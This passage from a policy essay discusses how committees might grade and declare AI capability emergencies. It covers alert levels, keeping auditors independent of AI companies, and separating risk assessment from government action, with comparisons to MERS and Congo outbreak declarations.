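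Graded levels let a committee match its response to the evidence. Gomez and colleagues propose an "alert", for example, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. Grades can also make it easier to put off a hard decision. According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director worried that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually and no single step seems to require action. South Korea's response to the warnings about MERS also suggests that an alert achieves little unless it requires someone to take a specific action.

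Independent assessors would make both alarms and refusals to declare an emergency more believable, but keeping them independent is difficult. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The November recommendations would therefore have California license auditors, and they raise the possibility that the state, rather than the company, would choose who examines a model. Assessors also need a legal right to access the model, because a company that controls access can still make their work slow or shallow.

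Finally, one body could assess the risk and governments could choose the measures. The assessors would publish their estimates of how likely the model was to have the capability and how likely it was to cause serious harm. Separating the two roles would prevent a repeat of June 2019, when the committee on Congo presented its doubts about the effects of a declaration as a finding that the outbreak did not qualify. It may also be the only version that the United States and China could accept, since each could share the assessment without giving anyone else power over its companies.

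The drawback is that governments could ignore the assessment. They could limit that risk by committing in advance to take a few small steps automatically after a finding, such as warning the operators of critical systems and using the US–China channel. A government would still decide separately on more drastic measures, such as ordering a shutdown, and would have to answer publicly for that decision.
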